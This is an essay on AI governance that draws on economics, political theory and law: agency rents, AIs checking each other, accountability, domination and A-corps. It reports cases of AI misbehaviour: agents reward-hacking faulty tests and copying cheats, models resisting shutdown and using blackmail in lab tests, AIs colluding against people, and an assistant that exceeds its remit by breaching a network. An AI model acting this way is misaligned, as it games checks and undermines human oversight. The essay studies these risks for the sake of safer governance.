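The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a scenario in which AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what people want, some systems seek influence for themselves, and people gradually lose their say over the future. The economist Robin Hanson took this to mean that smarter agents would extract enormous rents. He argued that economists have studied agency failures extensively, so anyone who says AI will be radically different needs to make the case for it.

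Christiano replied that his story needs only ordinary rents, because the trouble comes later, when AI systems use what they have accumulated. A medieval steward could take a normal fee every year, save for twenty years and then hire an army to seize the estate. A model of the steward's pay could be correct and still leave out the army. Research on agency rents therefore neither contradicts Christiano's story nor makes it more likely, but it could help estimate how fast AI systems might accumulate wealth.

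Principal-agent theory has less to offer on sudden disasters. Economists nearly always assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, whereas the fear about AI is that it will find a catastrophic action nobody has thought of. A model that assumes there are no surprises is not evidence that surprises are unlikely. Economists also rarely study principals who reason less well than their agents; by 2020 there seem to have been only two published models of this. Most models assume that courts can enforce contracts. The results also depend on details. Changing one number in the example cut the rent from 20 to 4.

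Hanson doesn't think these gaps justify ignoring the research. Real employers are often surprised by what their employees do, and he argues that economists would have good reason to add surprise to their models if leaving it out missed a large part of real agency problems. He also points out that critics can accuse any theory of relying on false assumptions. His defence is reasonable for AI systems about as capable as the people who employ them, but there is hardly any experience with much more capable systems from which to build a better model.

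### AI systems that check each other

If people are too slow to supervise advanced AI, other AI systems might do it for them. The Foresight Institute, which promotes long-term technologies, hopes that many different AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. The engineer Eric Drexler has suggested ways to make it hard for them to collude. Competing systems would propose answers and a varied set of critics would look for faults, so a single honest critic could expose a deception. The systems would start each task with no memory of earlier ones and receive only the information they needed.

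*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues mathematically that misalignment is inevitable and that nobody can fully control a group of AI agents. It therefore recommends a varied population of agents in which none can dominate and those that best serve human interests cooperate. In its experiments, open models behaved in more varied ways than proprietary ones. Such proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every case, but they don't show how often a particular system will misbehave. A more varied population may also include worse agents along with better ones.

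AIs that check each other might still fail to protect people. In the 1880s, the balance of power between rival European states gave each some protection from the others. In 1884 and 1885 they met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, with no African ruler taking part. To an African kingdom, they behaved much like one unchecked government. AI systems could similarly keep their agreements with each other and treat people as outsiders.

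Yudkowsky thinks powerful AIs could go further by reading each other's code, dividing up the future and adopting a shared goal. Such a bargain would be hard to verify, but the powers in Berlin reached a deal without being certain of each other's intentions. They only needed to prefer a deal to fighting each other, and to have little to fear from everyone else.

Rivalry between strong powers can also help weaker ones. Siam lost territory but stayed independent, partly because Britain and France both preferred an independent Siam to a shared border. Ethiopia bought weapons from competing European powers and used them to defeat Italy in 1896. Both countries had governments that could bargain and something that a stronger power wanted. People might do well among rival AIs for as long as they have the same two advantages.

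Rose Hadshar's forum notes on checks and balances list several possible purposes, including keeping any one actor from having too much power and preserving something like kindness in the system as a whole. A balance among AIs could keep any one of them from becoming too powerful without preserving that kindness.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Experiments can show whether AI agents keep each other honest in practice. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Breaking this rule to pass the test counted as cheating.

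Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Its results, from several of the experiments, varied enormously with what the agent could see:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
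| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Some agents also cheated without an example to follow. In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence.

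In a larger experiment, networks of 256 agents each contained one planted cheater, and every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. Cheating carried over more strongly within a single conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

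These results are evidence that the agents copied cheating rather than conspired. They didn't need each other's help to cheat, made no joint plan and had nobody in particular to deceive. Some may have just learned a method that worked, since unattributed cheating code also made lone agents cheat more. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect. To test for collusion, an experiment would have to give agents a goal they could reach only by working together and hiding their cooperation from an overseer.

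The results still matter for checks and balances, because an inspector is useless if it adopts the habits of those it inspects. The AI reviewer passed only 1 of 172 cheats, although it ran on the same model as the workers. This fits Holmes's point that it is easier to condemn a fault in others, even others with identical weights. Giving the same model separate roles may therefore help, at least when the reviewer has nothing to gain from approving bad work. However, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat copied it anyway.

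Results also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A mixed team might benefit from a member like this if its reports led to action. Vaid recommends using hidden tests before marking any work as accepted, and suggests letting honest agents reverse an acceptance, which would give them something like Madison's legal means of resistance. All the tasks involved programming with a single faulty test, so the rates may differ in a bank or a ministry.

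### Ruthless companies and captured regulators

One reassuring argument is that the institutions that restrain companies and states could also restrain AI systems whose goals we don't trust. Companies and states can be ruthless and much stronger than any individual, but courts, regulators, rivals and the press keep most of them within bounds without relying on their good intentions. In 1911, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies.

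*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) replies that licences, liability and sanctions all assume that the state can compel obedience. A superintelligence might foresee each attempt to limit it, or manipulate the people responsible. This is a strong objection for a system far beyond human ability. AI systems that still run on a company's machines are easier to control, because a court can give the company orders.

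But a regulator can come to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain, which economists call *regulatory capture*. In 1892 a railway president wanted to abolish the new commission that regulated American railways. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised him to leave it alone because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision but supervised almost nothing. He also expected it to become friendlier to the railways over time.

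Regulators can be captured without bribery when they rely on the companies they regulate for expertise. America's aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators face a similar shortage of expertise and may need AI to understand the systems they regulate. If that AI came from the company under inspection, it could influence the regulator without any job offers or campaign donations.

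The aircraft regulator eventually grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Regulatory capture is often partial, and a scandal can undo some of it. But regulators can learn this way only from disasters that they and the public survive.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes redesigning the balance of power instead of adding another regulator. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses, because of what the systems do, not because they are persons. It then considers each actor's economic and physical power, and its power over knowledge, public stories and official decisions. Each actor would help to check the other three. The scheme assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy. It would be hard to maintain if citizens, ministers and businesses all took advice from copies of the same AI, since they might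 then all be repeating that AI's views.

### Citizens and a state, people and AI

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare these cases in detail by listing four requirements for setting goals and reliably achieving them. An actor must be able to choose and change its goals. It needs a working *control loop*, which is a repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. It also needs *requisite variety*, which is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the goals of the people and systems it depends on must be sufficiently aligned with its own.

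A heating system with a working control loop can still lack requisite variety. It may measure the temperature and respond correctly but be too weak to warm a room in a blizzard. A powerful heater would also fail if it measured the temperature only once a year, because its control loop would be too slow.

| Requirement | Citizens facing a democratic state | People facing advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
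| Choosing and changing goals | Votes, parties and protests | Developers and customers choose; most people have little say |
| Observing, deciding and acting | Press, courts and elections, often slowly | Tests, logs and shutdown, mostly in companies' hands |
| Enough capacity | Large numbers, and work that the state needs | Control of hardware, but less leverage as machines replace labour |
| Aligned parts | Officials share many needs with citizens | Depends on training, and copies can share a fault |

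Citizens can control a government without directing every official. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd using a dog to move a flock without controlling each sheep. People could likewise control what matters to them without understanding every calculation inside an AI system, if they could notice bad results and correct them.

The capacity to check a ruler depends partly on timing. Chin and colleagues note that a society might stop being democratic if its elections were too far apart and nobody could remove a leader between them. Four years between elections is tolerable when rulers think at human speed. For an AI system that thought fifty times as fast, the same interval would be equivalent to two hundred years. People trying to control it would need automatic limits, or other AI systems that could respond in time.

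Having a power is also different from using it. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do. For example, a strong heater can be set never to run at full power. The US Congress has always had the power to remove a president through impeachment but has never done so. Similarly, a shutdown switch adds little to people's control if they would never dare to press it. The political scientist Mark Bovens treats being able to see what a powerful actor does as only one part of accountability.

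Keeping an agent under control can conflict with letting it handle surprises. A delivery company wants its drivers to follow the planned route, but drivers who may never leave it can't get around a closed road. Narrow limits on an AI system make it easier to control but less able to handle surprises, so businesses will often be tempted to loosen them. Governments face the same choice when they decide whether to give emergency powers to a president or a general.

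Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without anyone else gaining it. If AI-generated evidence floods the courts, judges may be unable to settle cases even though no AI is trying to rule. The courts would need more staff and better ways to tell real evidence from fake, and dividing power between branches of government wouldn't provide either.

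## Accountability when people cannot judge the power over them

Courts, auditors and voters can restrain a ruler only if they can tell when the ruler has done something wrong. Citizens have often lacked the facts, but once they have them, they can usually work out what happened, because their rulers think in much the same way as they do. With a superintelligence, they might have the facts and still be unable to work out what happened.

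### What a central bank has to explain

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), recounts how William I ordered English landowners in 1085 to report what they possessed, which his agents listed in the Domesday Book. Today authorities are supposed to answer to citizens instead. For Bovens, an accountable actor answers to a *forum*, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office, which can question it and pass judgement. *Transparency* means being open to view, *answerability* means having to justify oneself to the forum, and a *sanction* is a consequence the actor may face.

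A central bank has all three, although most of the people it affects couldn't do its job. The Bank of England publishes its forecasts and the minutes of its meetings. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2% target, the governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. Members of Parliament also question the governor in public. Ministers decide whether to reappoint the outside members of the committee that sets interest rates, and Parliament can change the law that gives the bank its powers.

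Bovens argues that transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because publishing a document doesn't oblige anyone to read it and ask questions. The consequences needn't be legal, though. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner, gave a job to her dentist. In 2006 the European Court of Justice ruled that she had breached her duties but imposed no penalty, and by then the publicity had wrecked her career. The forum also doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman can usually only recommend a remedy, but parliament can then put pressure on the minister. An AI evaluator such as METR is in a similar position, except that no parliament has to act on its reports.

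One part of accountability can be weak while the others work. Until 1994 the US Federal Reserve didn't announce changes in its interest-rate target, and traders had to infer them from its dealings in the market. Its chairman still testified to Congress, and in 1978 President Carter replaced Arthur Burns as chairman after years of high inflation.

### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed, without needing to say so, that rulers and ruled think at a roughly comparable level. John Rawls, for example, held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, for reasons they can understand.

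To see what depends on this assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited public job, such as checking whether countries are complying with a treaty. Elected governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or replace the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the system honestly tries to do its job. He then applies six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research.

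| Test | What it asks | Rost's result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a right to govern, for reasons that citizens can assess? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new theory |
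| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

The system fails on subsidiarity because its responsibilities would keep growing. If it managed a river treaty well, legislatures might put it in charge of irrigation, and then farming. It might exceed its powers in a drought and save so many lives that nobody would want to object afterwards. Since water affects energy, health and trade, it could always find a good reason to coordinate those too. Legislatures might approve each step in a fair vote, but together the steps would leave elected governments with little to do.

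Existing limits on this kind of growth are weak even between human institutions. If enough national parliaments object that a proposed European law deals with something countries should handle themselves, the European Commission has to review the proposal, but it can still go ahead. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about the right to take collective action, such as strikes. The Commission rejected their objection but withdrew the proposal anyway, saying that national governments didn't support it.

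Rost's most original claim is that safeguards which normally fail separately would fail together if nobody could judge what the authority was doing. Citizens need to understand an authority's reasons before they can accept them, a parliament needs to evaluate its performance before it can question it, and opponents need to recognise a bad decision before they can contest it. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would therefore all suffer at once. If three safeguards each miss one abuse in ten, one abuse in a thousand gets past all three when they fail independently, but one in ten does when they always fail in the same cases.

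Human safeguards can fail together even without a superintelligence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks, rating agencies and regulators relied on similar mistaken assumptions about American house prices. But investigators could later reconstruct what the bankers had done and explain it to legislators, who then changed the rules. Investigators would have much more trouble doing this if a superintelligence had made decisions they couldn't follow even in hindsight.

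Family life suggests a gap in the argument. Small children can't judge their parents' reasons, so teachers, doctors and courts hold parents to account for them. Children are protected because somebody can judge the parent and is on the child's side. Other AI systems might do this for people, and Rost accepts that several superintelligences with different objectives could change his results. People would then have to find out whether the systems protecting them were on their side, without the advantage children have of protectors who were once children themselves.

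Rost also considers the objection that the result is circular. The tests come from democratic theory, which values reasons that citizens can follow, and he applies them to a system he has defined as beyond citizens' understanding. He replies that the tests aren't rigged, because they give varied results for existing institutions. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection for superintelligence, the one case that matters, because its failure on legitimacy follows almost directly from his definition. The argument is more useful for finding out which safeguards depend on understanding than as evidence that a superintelligence would govern badly.

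### The dictator who went home

*Corrigibility* is a system's willingness to accept correction or shutdown, even when it could resist. The closest historical case Rost finds is the Roman dictator. In an emergency, the Romans could give one man almost complete power for up to six months, provided he preserved the constitution. According to tradition, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, defeated the enemy within sixteen days and immediately resigned.

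Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other leading Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he hadn't. It stopped working when those conditions changed. By the first century BC, generals commanded professional soldiers who relied on them for pay and land. Sulla became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC, though he eventually resigned. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life, and the senators who objected could find no way to remove him except to kill him.

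A superintelligence that could overpower everyone would meet none of these conditions, and Rost sees few reasons why it would still accept correction. It might want to, but only if someone had already solved the problem of giving it the right goals. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to build such a capable system that way. Or it might conclude that it can govern better if people trust it. Cincinnatus may have reasoned similarly, but the Romans didn't have to rely on his reasoning alone.

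### Hidden reasoning and reasoning nobody can follow

Rost distinguishes two reasons people might fail to understand a decision. *Opacity* means they lack the tools or the permission to see how someone reached it. *Incomprehensibility* means they can see everything and still can't follow it.

COMPAS, a program used in sentencing, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It is opaque because its developer kept the method a trade secret, not because the method was too complex for people to understand. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult it, but required a warning about its limitations and did not let its score decide the sentence. Researchers later found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had only a few facts about each defendant. Disclosure would have let people understand the method, but the court could not compel it.

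Better interpretability tools may reduce opacity, but they would not help with reasoning that exceeds human ability. Rost contrasts a judge's 200-page opinion, which a determined reader could get through, with a calculation that no human could follow at any length. He expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible because limiting it to reasoning that people could follow would remove the advantage that made it worth consulting.

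Mathematics is a good test of that claim. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. That number is 2<sup>67</sup> minus 1, which people had once believed to be prime. Cole said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but his audience could check them in minutes without knowing how he had found them.

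Longer proofs are harder to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, reliant on huge computer calculations, that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to rewrite the proof for programs that check every step against fixed rules. The core of such a program can be short enough for people to inspect, so they can have good reason to trust a result even if nobody could hold the whole proof in mind.

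Rost's claim is too strong for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. A superintelligence could search for an answer by any method, and people would lose nothing by insisting on an answer they could verify. Some public decisions involve such problems. If an AI system produces a timetable for a national railway, engineers can check that no two trains need the same track at once. If it reports that a country has hidden a missile factory at a certain place, inspectors can visit the site to check.

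But inspectors can't confirm that a country has *no* hidden factories by visiting one place. And many decisions have no agreed rule for what counts as correct. A machine could prove that a tax policy maximises welfare, but only after somebody had defined welfare mathematically, and people would reasonably disagree about the definition.

Checking that a decision works also doesn't tell people why it works. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer. In some of these positions, the winner needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate, and strong players can't explain the purpose of most of them. They know that the moves win, which is enough in chess. But someone who loses their home because of a planning decision may want to know why, and an assurance that the decision was checked and works is not the kind of reason Rawls had in mind.

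### The kind master

Philip Pettit, the philosopher who worked with List on group agency, thinks that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. In his account, someone *dominates* you if they can interfere arbitrarily in your choices, meaning that nothing forces them to respect your interests as you see them. A slave with a kind master may do as they like, but only because the master allows it. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of freedom, which requires not only open doors but also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less with impunity.

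People can also interfere without dominating. If an alcoholic asks a friend to lock up the drinks, the friend restricts the alcoholic's choices but does so on the alcoholic's own instructions.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to AI. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow argues that even the luckiest pets live at their owner's pleasure. His argument has roughly this form:

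1. People should want to be free, and freedom requires that nobody dominates them.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's lives, and they would have no way to stop it.
3. It would have this power even if it were friendly and never used it.
4. So people should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

A government also has the power to interfere in people's lives. Sparrow replies that a democratic government doesn't dominate its citizens if it has to justify what it does and they can check its power when they aren't convinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it.

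By that standard, many existing states do dominate their people. North Koreans cannot contest their government's decisions, and since 2010 governments elsewhere have defeated most of the movements that tried to remove them. Even good democracies only partly meet the standard. A refugee waiting for an official's decision has no vote and often no lawyer, and a farmer in another country can't vote against the government whose drones fly overhead. Pettit wondered whether people could sustain the kind of state he recommends. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) quotes him as saying that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could do it.

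So domination seems to be a matter of degree, depending on how many people can contest a decision, how quickly they can do it, and what they must sacrifice to do so. A superintelligence that nobody could override would be at the far end of the scale, with the worst dictatorships. It would also be harder to reform. Rost points out that people who want to end domination by an institution can replace its officials or reduce its powers, but neither would work if the power came from the system's intelligence.

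But intelligence gives a system power over people only if the system can act on the world. A brilliant system with no access to money, weapons or the internet would have much less capacity to interfere. Sparrow assumes that it could think its way around any such limit, but he calls this "an article of faith in the literature on superintelligence".

Luck thinks Sparrow's argument may prove too much, because it would also count against God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him. Anyone who would be glad if such a God existed therefore has to reject part of the argument. Some atheists, such as the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who compared heaven to North Korea, accept the conclusion instead.

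One might reply that God is incapable of acting badly, while a friendly AI could act badly but wouldn't. Sparrow doubts that a system with fixed limits on what it could want would count as an agent. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. If Luck is right, a system that could never want to harm people would be less like a master. But people would have to be sure that the system could never want this, and they could be wrong.

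Luck's comparison is most damaging to the claim that domination is bad enough to outweigh everything else. People accept some domination for the sake of other things, as when patients let a surgeon anesthetize them. But patients choose their surgeon and wake up a few hours later. People would have only one chance to decide whether to accept a superintelligence they could not remove, and the decision would bind many who had no say in it.

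### Knowing best and having the right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone has the right to command others because they know better. A doctor may know better than you do that you should stop smoking, but this doesn't entitle the doctor to lock you in your house. Expertise is a reason to listen to someone, but the right to command has to come from something else, such as consent or a fair vote. On this view, a superintelligence could give excellent advice about everything and still have no right to rule.

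The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps you do what you already have reason to do. On this view, expertise can give someone authority. Walkers on a glacier, for example, have reason to avoid falling into a crevasse, so they do better to obey a good guide than to argue about each step. They don't need to understand how the guide reads the snow, as long as they know that people who follow this guide tend to come back.

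Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate AI government, but it requires people to judge the track record for themselves. This becomes difficult when the authority changes the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. A capable system could also influence the statistics people use to judge it. For example, it could lower the unemployment rate by moving people into pointless training courses. People could choose better measures, but at some point the system might be the only one able to tell whether a measure still reflected what they cared about.

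Governments could avoid part of this problem by running experiments. They could let the system set school timetables or hospital budgets in a hundred randomly chosen districts, leave another hundred alone, and ask the residents of both how they were doing. This would show the difference the system made, as long as it couldn't influence the survey. But governments can't repeat wars or constitutional crises to make such comparisons, and authority matters most in those situations.

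A good record in small matters is also weak evidence about large ones. Every trip the guide leads crosses the glacier, so the guide's record includes the most dangerous thing the guide will ever do. A superintelligence might behave well for years and then face a choice unlike any it has faced before. Even if Raz is right that a track record can create authority, that authority should extend only to the kinds of decisions the record covers.

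### What a fine can do to a company

People can sometimes punish an organisation without understanding it, because they only need to know that it did harm and what it values. Companies are the easiest case. Suppose a company can gain 10 million by dumping waste and has a one in five chance of being caught. A fine of 40 million would cost it 8 million on average, so dumping would still be profitable. The fine must be more than 50 million for dumping to lose money on average.

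But if the company has only 30 million in assets, no fine can cost it more than about 6 million on average, and it will do better by breaking the law. *Limited liability* makes this worse, because the owners can lose only what they invested. This is one reason governments make some dangerous businesses buy insurance and courts sometimes imprison managers. After Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, it paid tens of billions of euros, and a few of its managers went to prison.

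States are much harder to punish. According to Bovens, most European countries exempt all public bodies from criminal liability. In 2007 Britain, France and the Netherlands allowed the prosecution of local public bodies but not of the organs of the state, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland allowed both. One practical reason for the exemption is that if a court fines a ministry, taxpayers provide the money and the treasury gets it back.

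Foreign courts can rarely hold a state accountable, because states are usually immune from each other's courts. Italian courts allowed Luigi Ferrini, whom German forces had deported for forced labour in 1944, to sue Germany. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing such claims, although Germany fully acknowledged the crimes. The case involved considerable transparency and explanation, but Germany faced no sanction.

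Because a state is made up of people, those who want to punish it can prosecute its officials, as at Nuremberg, or rely on voters and other countries. An AI system has no officials to imprison. Its operators can shut it down or restrict what it may do. They can also retrain it, which no court can do to an official. Retraining corrects the system after it has caused harm, but it deters harm only if the system expects to be retrained and has goals that retraining would interfere with. Such a system would also have a reason to hide what it did.

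### Many hands

Before anyone can impose a penalty, they have to know who did the harm. This is difficult to find out when many people contributed to a decision, which Bovens calls the *problem of many hands*. The official who proposed a policy may have left before it began, and the official who carried it out may never have agreed with it. Bovens describes four ways a court can assign responsibility. It can hold the whole organisation responsible, the person at the top, every member equally, or each member for their own contribution. On moral grounds, he prefers judging members by their own contributions to blaming the person at the top or every member equally, but outsiders often struggle to work out who contributed what.

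Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a version of the problem in which no person carries out the act. In 2030 you let your AI assistant speed up your home internet. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents to look at nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because your house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist. One version of the assistant is recorded as having approved the connection, but nobody admits to having run that version.

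Bovens's four methods work differently here. Holding one copy responsible achieves little if it existed for only twenty minutes. Punishing every member of a group is usually unjust, since it treats a clerk like the director who gave the order. Treating all members alike makes more sense for copies of one model, because they are likely to share a fault and the developer can correct them together. Holding the person at the top responsible works only if someone is clearly in charge, and in this story the user, three developers and a network service could each blame another.

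Blaming the wrong AI system does not deter harm. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins. If Anna takes the blame for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is content when either succeeds, a court has to punish both to deter them. Nobody yet knows how to tell which case applies to AI systems. In tests by Palisade Research, models that already resisted shutdown did so somewhat more when researchers told them that no other copy existed, which hints that the answer may vary.

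### Whether a machine should be its own legal person

Companies are legal persons, which means that they can own property, sign contracts and go to court in their own names. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Simon Chesterman, a law professor, argues against this in *From Slaves to Synths?*. He accepts that a state could make an AI system a legal person, since India has done it for temples and New Zealand for a river. His case for not doing so runs roughly as follows:

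1. A company consists of people, so courts can ultimately trace what it does to managers and shareholders.
2. An AI system consists of no one, and even its makers may not be able to explain what it did.
3. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car.
4. The car owns nothing, so the pedestrian would get nothing.
5. So personhood would protect the people who made the machine and would punish no one.

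Chesterman says that an AI system treated as a legal person would lack "assets, conscience, or mortality", which penalties normally act on. He would keep responsibility with people by making AI actions traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight, and requiring owners to set money aside for possible harm. An AI system could still make contracts, but only on behalf of a person, as trading programs already do.

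Arbel and colleagues agree that every AI action should be traceable to a person, but they don't think this is enough. If an employee commits murder, punishing only the employer would be absurd, because the employer usually couldn't have foreseen it and the employee could easily have refrained. Similarly, they think people will often be unable to predict or monitor what their AI agents do, so the law should also give the agents a reason to behave.

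Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that identifiable people own and AI systems run. It would have a secret digital key, and the law would recognise only actions signed with that key. The AI system in charge could give others limited permissions, such as letting one copy inspect a network and another spend up to $100. A bank could check a permission in a public register, and an investigator could trace an illegal payment back to the A-corp and its owners. They expect that governments would eventually have to make registration compulsory for AI systems that deal with the public.

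They think a penalty could target money and computing power, which an AI system needs for almost any goal. This instrumental convergence is usually a reason to fear AI, but here it would give courts something to threaten. The system would only have to recognise that an A-corp which loses a lawsuit has less to spend on its goals. It wouldn't need to feel fear or regret. The agency rents that such systems might earn would give them more to lose.

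This would also spare courts from working out which copies share a goal. The system that held the key would have a strong reason to share it only with systems it trusted, since the A-corp would bear the penalty for any crime they committed. A-corps whose key was shared with the wrong systems would go bankrupt. In time, each surviving A-corp should behave like a single agent, even if nobody outside knew how many AI systems it contained.

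The two sides are closer than they appear. Chesterman's pedestrian gets nothing because the car owns nothing, but an A-corp would own property. Chesterman also allows that people might set up companies for AI systems, as long as any limit on liability is transparent. The main risk is that owners would put too little money into these companies. An A-corp that owned $30,000 and could do millions of dollars in damage would be in the same position as the company dumping waste. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability by default, and rely on courts to make them pay when they had provided too little money or used the A-corp for fraud. Compulsory insurance would be more reliable because it would be in place before an accident.

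Arbel and colleagues also go too far in saying that penalties for owners deter nothing when the owners couldn't have prevented the harm. An owner who must pay for every accident, whether or not anyone was careless, has a reason to use fewer risky agents or none. Making owners pay on this basis doesn't require the owner to understand the agent, or the court to understand either.

A-corps would offer the least protection against the largest dangers. A fine would do little to deter a system whose plan would leave no courts to enforce it. Arbel and colleagues answer that other A-corps would profit from a stable legal order and help defend it. They might, but they could defend an order that served themselves and excluded others, as the powers that met in Berlin did. Voters could tax A-corps that became very rich, provided voters still had enough influence.

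The proposal also assumes that an AI system has a private owner whom a court can punish. If a ministry used the same system to decide who received benefits or who went on a list of suspects, the state's treasury would pay any fine. In most European countries, prosecutors couldn't charge the ministry at all.

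## The claim that states and companies are the real danger

A ministry that no court can punish is dangerous with or without AI. Some writers therefore conclude that people who fear AI should worry first about the powerful organisations that already exist. Their arguments differ, but each depends on a claim about AI that readers can check against what AI systems were doing in 2026.

### Companies with a drive to survive

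The risk of a takeover by robots is very small, according to Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. Kuipers, a computer scientist, worries more about companies:

1. A company has goals, makes plans and acts on them, so it meets a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent.
2. Companies compete, and the ones that survive are those that gather and protect wealth. This gives them a survival drive.
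3. They use their wealth to influence voters and laws.
4. People design robots, which may or may not have a survival drive.
5. So the artificial agents that most need governing are the companies already here.

Kuipers argues that a large company is a different agent from even its most powerful member, citing as evidence Apple's forcing out of its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985. He fears that companies will subjugate people, much as people have subjugated chickens and dairy cows. He doesn't expect companies to wipe people out, just as those animals aren't facing extinction.

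Kuipers also doesn't think companies have to behave badly. In 1919 a Michigan court held that a company exists mainly to make money for its shareholders. But directors may still consider workers, neighbours and the environment if they can show that this serves shareholders in the long run. A company with a lot of coastal property, for example, could justify spending on climate change. Shame keeps many people honest when the law doesn't. Companies can't feel it, so Kuipers hopes they can learn to use the consciences of the people inside them.

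Kuipers's claim about robots looks weaker than it did in 2012. In laboratory tests, models from several companies have used blackmail to avoid being shut down. The tests were contrived, and occasional resistance is not a steady drive. But on his account, nobody had to design the drive in companies, because competition removed those that lacked it. Competition between AI models could have a similar effect. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its chatbot, and so many users protested that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. People had become attached to the model, which needn't have planned this, and models that people are attached to last longer. But developers choose what to train next, so the process is more like breeding dogs than natural selection, and it could favour obedience as easily as self-preservation.

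Kuipers also imagined a financial company with no human workers or shareholders. His own remedy would fail there because it relies on the consciences of people within the company. Such a company would be an AI system with money, so it would make little sense to ask whether companies or AI were the greater danger.

### An alliance between governments and AI

The political theorist David Runciman presented the comparison at an AI research conference in *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017) and developed it in his book *The Handover* (2023). According to Publishers Weekly's summary of the book, people began in the seventeenth century to combine into "artificial persons", the modern state and the corporation, which can pursue projects that outlast any human life. Runciman calls them "artificial versions of ourselves" (quoted in a hostile review in New Statesman, 2023).

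Runciman thinks AI is unlikely to master the world by itself, according to the Kirkus review of *The Handover*. He worries more about what it could do together with a state or company. The Apple Books page for *The Handover* quotes the critic Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who read the book as arguing that even a democratic government and a fairly safe AI could together derail civilisation. If so, aligning AI with a government's wishes is not enough, because the government may want the wrong things or not notice what it is doing.

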